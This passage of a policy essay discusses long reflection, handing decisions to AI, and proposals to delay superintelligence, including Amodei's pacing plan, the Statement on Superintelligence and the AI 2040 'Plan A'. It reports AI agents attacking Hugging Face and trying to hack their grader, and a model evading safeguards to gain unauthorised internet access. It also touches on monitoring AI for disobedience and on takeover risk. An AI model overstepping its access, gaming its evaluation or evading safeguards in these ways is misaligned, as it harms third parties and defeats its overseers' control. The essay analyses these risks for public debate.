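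Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The animal lover is then worse off whether they give in or refuse. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could offset much of what bargaining had gained, at least for anyone who thinks suffering counts for more than happiness. The result also depends on who takes part in the bargaining. If a handful of people hold all the power, the view that most deserves consideration may have nobody to bargain for it.

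### When reflection could stop

A rule that reflection continues until people agree gives any determined group a veto, as does a requirement of broad societal consensus. People might also agree too easily, through pressure or boredom. In an interview that MichaelA's readers quote, Ord sets a higher standard: a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than an end to fighting between the political factions of the day. This standard describes success well, but nobody could tell at the time whether they had met it.

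People could judge whether to keep deliberating by tracking how often minds change. More reflection is probably worthwhile while new arguments still change people's views, and there is less reason to wait once hardly anyone has changed their view for several generations. Surveys could measure this, but they could not distinguish people who have considered every argument from people who have stopped listening.

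Compromise can serve as a fallback. Before the reflection begins, the parties could agree on a date after which they will divide whatever they still dispute by a fixed method. MacAskill once suggested giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, about a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. Such a fallback prevents any group from blocking a settlement forever, but it can also weaken the incentive to agree earlier. A group that expects 60 percent under the fallback has no selfish reason to accept less, and might do best by holding out until the date arrives.

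So people could act once they reached a compromise, even if they still disagreed. A compromise would not show that anyone had found the right answer, and it would protect only those who can bargain or have someone to bargain for them. If reflection ends in a bargain, it would make sense for the parties to start by dividing only what they could still take back, such as a few nearby planets, and leave most of the universe undivided while people kept arguing.

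### A deep reflection done largely by AI

Many of these difficulties would shrink if the reflection were short, and *For A Deep Reflection* argues that it could be. Once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than people could in 1,000 years. A rival would have less time to break the agreement, and the reflection would not depend on the patience of 500 generations. According to the paper, Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years.

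In 2020, Stocker considered an extreme case. By an estimate he cites, all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. It could therefore repeat all that thinking a million times a second. Stocker objected that people would first have to build the computer, and might make irreversible mistakes before they finished. He also doubted that moral philosophy is mainly a matter of computation.

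As with other public decisions, AI can speed up moral reflection only so much if people have to take part. If AI could instantly do 99 percent of a reflection that would take humans 1,000 years, the part left to people would still take ten years. For the reflection to take only a few years, people would have to do less than 1 percent of it.

Faster thinking wouldn't guarantee agreement either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person using AI to simulate millions of years of their own reflection, billions of times over. But people would start from different views and choose differently trained advisers, and many would ignore a conclusion they disliked. The conclusion might also be impossible to explain to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters.

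Bentham's Bulldog (2026) concludes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most of the important decisions. The AI systems would first have to show that they were not scheming, were good at philosophy, and would change their values in response to good arguments. They would also need stable preferences, enough intelligence, and a record of sound decisions on smaller matters. If there were no moral truths to find, they would act as a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For instance, if half of humanity would end up as totalists, totalists would get half the seats.

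He compares this to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives, while people might have no way to reverse a full handover to AI, since he expects it to include control of the legal system. His condition that the AI be willing to change its mind protects against some errors, but the AI would still judge which arguments are good. MacAskill took a different position in 2018. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI to supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences relevant to moral questions, while people made the judgements, at least for a very long time.

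People could make an AI's moral conclusions their own by following the argument, raising objections and remaining free to reject it, just as a stranger's proof can become part of mathematics if mathematicians can check it. A forecast of what people would think after ideal reflection may be excellent advice, like the verdict of a mini-public, but it would not mean that they had consented.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that people who insist on understanding everything may condemn far more beings than there are humans to a worse future. If the AI were right, that would be a terrible loss. But people who could not follow its reasoning would have no way to tell whether it was right. They could reasonably take its advice on a reversible step and see how it turned out. If the step were irreversible, they would be acting on trust, even if the AI had done the equivalent of many centuries of thinking.

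## The criteria applied to superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people can still decide whether to build one. Many leading AI companies aim to do so within a decade, and their systems are improving quickly. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, recently threw mathematicians into disarray. There may never be a specific date for the decision, because companies get closer with each new model and may not know in advance which one will be the first superintelligence.

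### What people know and can still reverse

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, the decision window has only recently opened. His company would have lost business in a pause, but his argument, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, doesn't depend on his motives.

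People have learned that developers can lose control of the systems they already have. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei points out that nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that they also tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence about current safeguards, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

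Experts still disagree widely on that question. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30 percent, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Companies can still switch off the models on their own servers. But they can't recall a stolen model or a published training method, and people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence that resisted. The time available to deliberate is also shrinking gradually as chips and algorithms improve. Blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no government will be able to check that others are keeping an agreement.

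### How much time is left

In the AI Futures Project's main scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing, which leaves three or four years. That is enough time for a good mini-public, and perhaps for a national law, but Britain took six years to turn the Warnock report into law. A treaty on AI would also need inspection technology that Alexander thinks is one or two years away.

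The date could easily be wrong. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. A government that plans for 2030 could therefore be too late, and waiting for a firmer date may not help because there may never be one.

Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Legislatures have not sped up, so this is a small version of the century in a decade. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

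### Two requests for more time

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not ask for a pause. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

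In September Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers spent it on alignment. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
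3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The letter's signatories wanted time for industry, government and society at large. Under Amodei's plan, researchers inside AI companies would do most of the work. He also mentions more time for "necessary public deliberations", but none of his three steps provides it.

A year or two may be too short even for the technical work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that the United States probably can't gain enough time without an international agreement.

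### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 62 million people die every year, so if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying all its benefits by two years would result in about 12 million more deaths. This is the best argument against slowing down, and Bostrom formalizes it in his timing model.

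Delaying superintelligence does less harm if people can get most of its benefits without it. Semafor's *View* argues that current AI could support years of innovation and economic growth even if companies stopped developing more capable systems. Nobody knows how many cures would require smarter AI.

Developers could also make AI safer without delaying it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the main example, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures rest on assumed risks, so they illustrate a trade-off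 and are not predictions. More capable AI still arrives on the original date in this example, so the public gets no extra time to deliberate.

### Who has been asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing it. They would lift the prohibition only after two conditions hold:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
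2. There is "strong public buy-in".

More than 50,000 people had signed by November 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They included Nobel laureates and politicians from the left and the right. The number shows that concern is widespread, but signatories choose themselves, so they aren't a representative sample of the public.

Researchers could measure scientific consensus with an annual anonymous survey. Governments might lift the prohibition when, for example, 90 percent of AI scientists put the chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000. Someone would have to choose both numbers and decide whether to count company researchers, who often know the newest systems best but may lose money if the prohibition continues. Zvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the Statement even though he doubts anyone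 can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

Public buy-in is as hard to define as the "broad societal consensus" of 2015. Measuring it by poll, referendum or a set of mini-publics could produce different results. The Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, or whether "strong" means 60 percent or 90.

The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports three results:

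- 5 percent supported the current situation, which the institute described as unregulated development.
- 73 percent supported robust regulation.
- 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because the other 95 percent could include people with no opinion and people who would welcome a race under better rules. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute had. But it polled only people in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

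The 64 percent figure, even if accurate, shows only support for the Statement's first condition. It doesn't show whether those people would want superintelligence once scientists agreed, as the second condition requires.

The poll also didn't require respondents to deliberate. They could support waiting without considering which medical treatments might be delayed or what China might do in the meantime. A deliberative poll in several countries could show whether people would give the same answer after hearing the arguments. Meta's 2023 forum was similar, but it asked about chatbots.

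The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that the Statement's supporters don't explain how anyone would enforce it. He thinks a worldwide prohibition would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, and he can't see how existing research could continue until somebody had proved superintelligence safe. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of the Statement as an expression of values, but it doesn't help much with enforcement, because a dangerous training run is harder for an inspector to detect than a child working in a factory.

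One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably few have, but people could correct their mistakes with most of those technologies, so they had less need to agree beforehand.

### Whether anyone can refuse

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accept that no company can realistically slow down alone. Governments have the same problem. Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert says that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

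President Trump is also unwilling. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration has taken smaller steps, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a voluntary accord that encourages companies to accept outside evaluators. Semafor reported that China's foreign minister has said Beijing is speeding up plans for a global organisation for AI cooperation. None of these steps commits either country to slowing down, but the hotline and the proposed organisation would give them ways to discuss it.

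Companies have shown they can stop some work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

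These pauses gave society very little extra time. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues, so most of the progress towards later models continues too. A permanent 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would gain about two months. All these estimates depend on an uncertain forecast of how AI will speed up its own development.

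The companies have described technical uses for the time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. OpenAI also said it was focusing on safety and security. The reported uses do not include public deliberation. Citizens could hold their own debates during a pause, but the companies alone decide when to resume. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if he was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

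### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which contains a detailed proposal, called "Plan A", for an agreement between the United States and China. The plan is written as a story in which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the story, the two governments stop the development of new models in 2029 while people go on using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035 they gradually allow more capable AI, up to the level of the best human experts. They hold it there until about 2040, while huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Other AI systems and people watch them for signs of disobedience. Alexander explains that these safeguards would not work with a superintelligence, so nobody builds one until the research is finished.

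People would also use these years to decide which values to give AI, and whether it should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths itself. Plan A offers the hope that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and politicians understand their choices. The plan therefore provides time for public deliberation, but it depends on AI advice being honest before researchers have finished making AI trustworthy.

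Neither country would have to trust the other. Their inspectors would control the supply of new AI chips, find existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both sides could monitor. The authors think inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and estimate that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a further safeguard, under which each country could destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement. Breaking the agreement would then gain a country much less than in the earlier example of North and South.

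One argument against waiting longer is that arms treaties tend to break down, hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and better technology makes cheating easier. Another is that war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people wait for AI that might prevent them.

Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The plan deliberately assumes an unusually wise American government, though its account of China's behaviour is meant to be realistic. It is therefore useful for showing what success would require, but it gives no reason to expect success.

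Other critics think the plan would fail even with good leaders. In an online discussion, one reader told the AI Futures Project that researchers free to share ideas would probably discover an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. He wanted to restrict what researchers can publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter added that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The plan includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but if one this efficient appeared anyway, neither openness nor secrecy would protect the agreement.

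Some critics want a much longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that industry would lose money. Kokotajlo thinks a longer halt might be better than Plan A.

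The plan is weakest on whose agreement counts. Washington and Beijing would make the rules, and Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Those countries, where about four in five people live, would receive a share of the wealth. Around 2040 the two powers would also give AI control over nuclear weapons, to prevent coups and war. This would be among the most consequential steps in the plan, and most of humanity would have no vote on it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, observes that the text seems carefully worded to avoid calling this handover wise.

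### Readiness and when to stop

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough to wield the power AI would bring. The record on the five abilities that make up institutional maturity is uneven. Foresight is the strongest, since researchers and executives have described the dangers of superintelligence before anyone has built it. Much of the expertise is inside AI companies, and outside evaluators still depend on them for access. The White House accord is voluntary, so enforcement is weak. OpenAI's September pause is a modest sign that a company can correct a mistake, though the pause came only after a model had got past its safeguards.

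Training inspectors and giving evaluators a legal right of access could take a few years. Another commenter on Plan A suggested using several decades to make people more intelligent, but Kokotajlo thought that raising the whole population's intelligence very far was unlikely even within 60 years.

The proposals also differ on when waiting should end. Under the Statement, it ends when scientists and the public agree, with no set date. Plan A aims for about 2040, though Alexander would let people wait until 2100 for superintelligence itself if trustworthy AI systems reported that they needed that long to make it safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which he would raise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable.

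Altman's rule would let people stop at each level and change their minds, as long as they still controlled the AI. But it would need a reliable measure of how much smarter than people an AI is, and someone other than its developer to decide when confidence is high enough.
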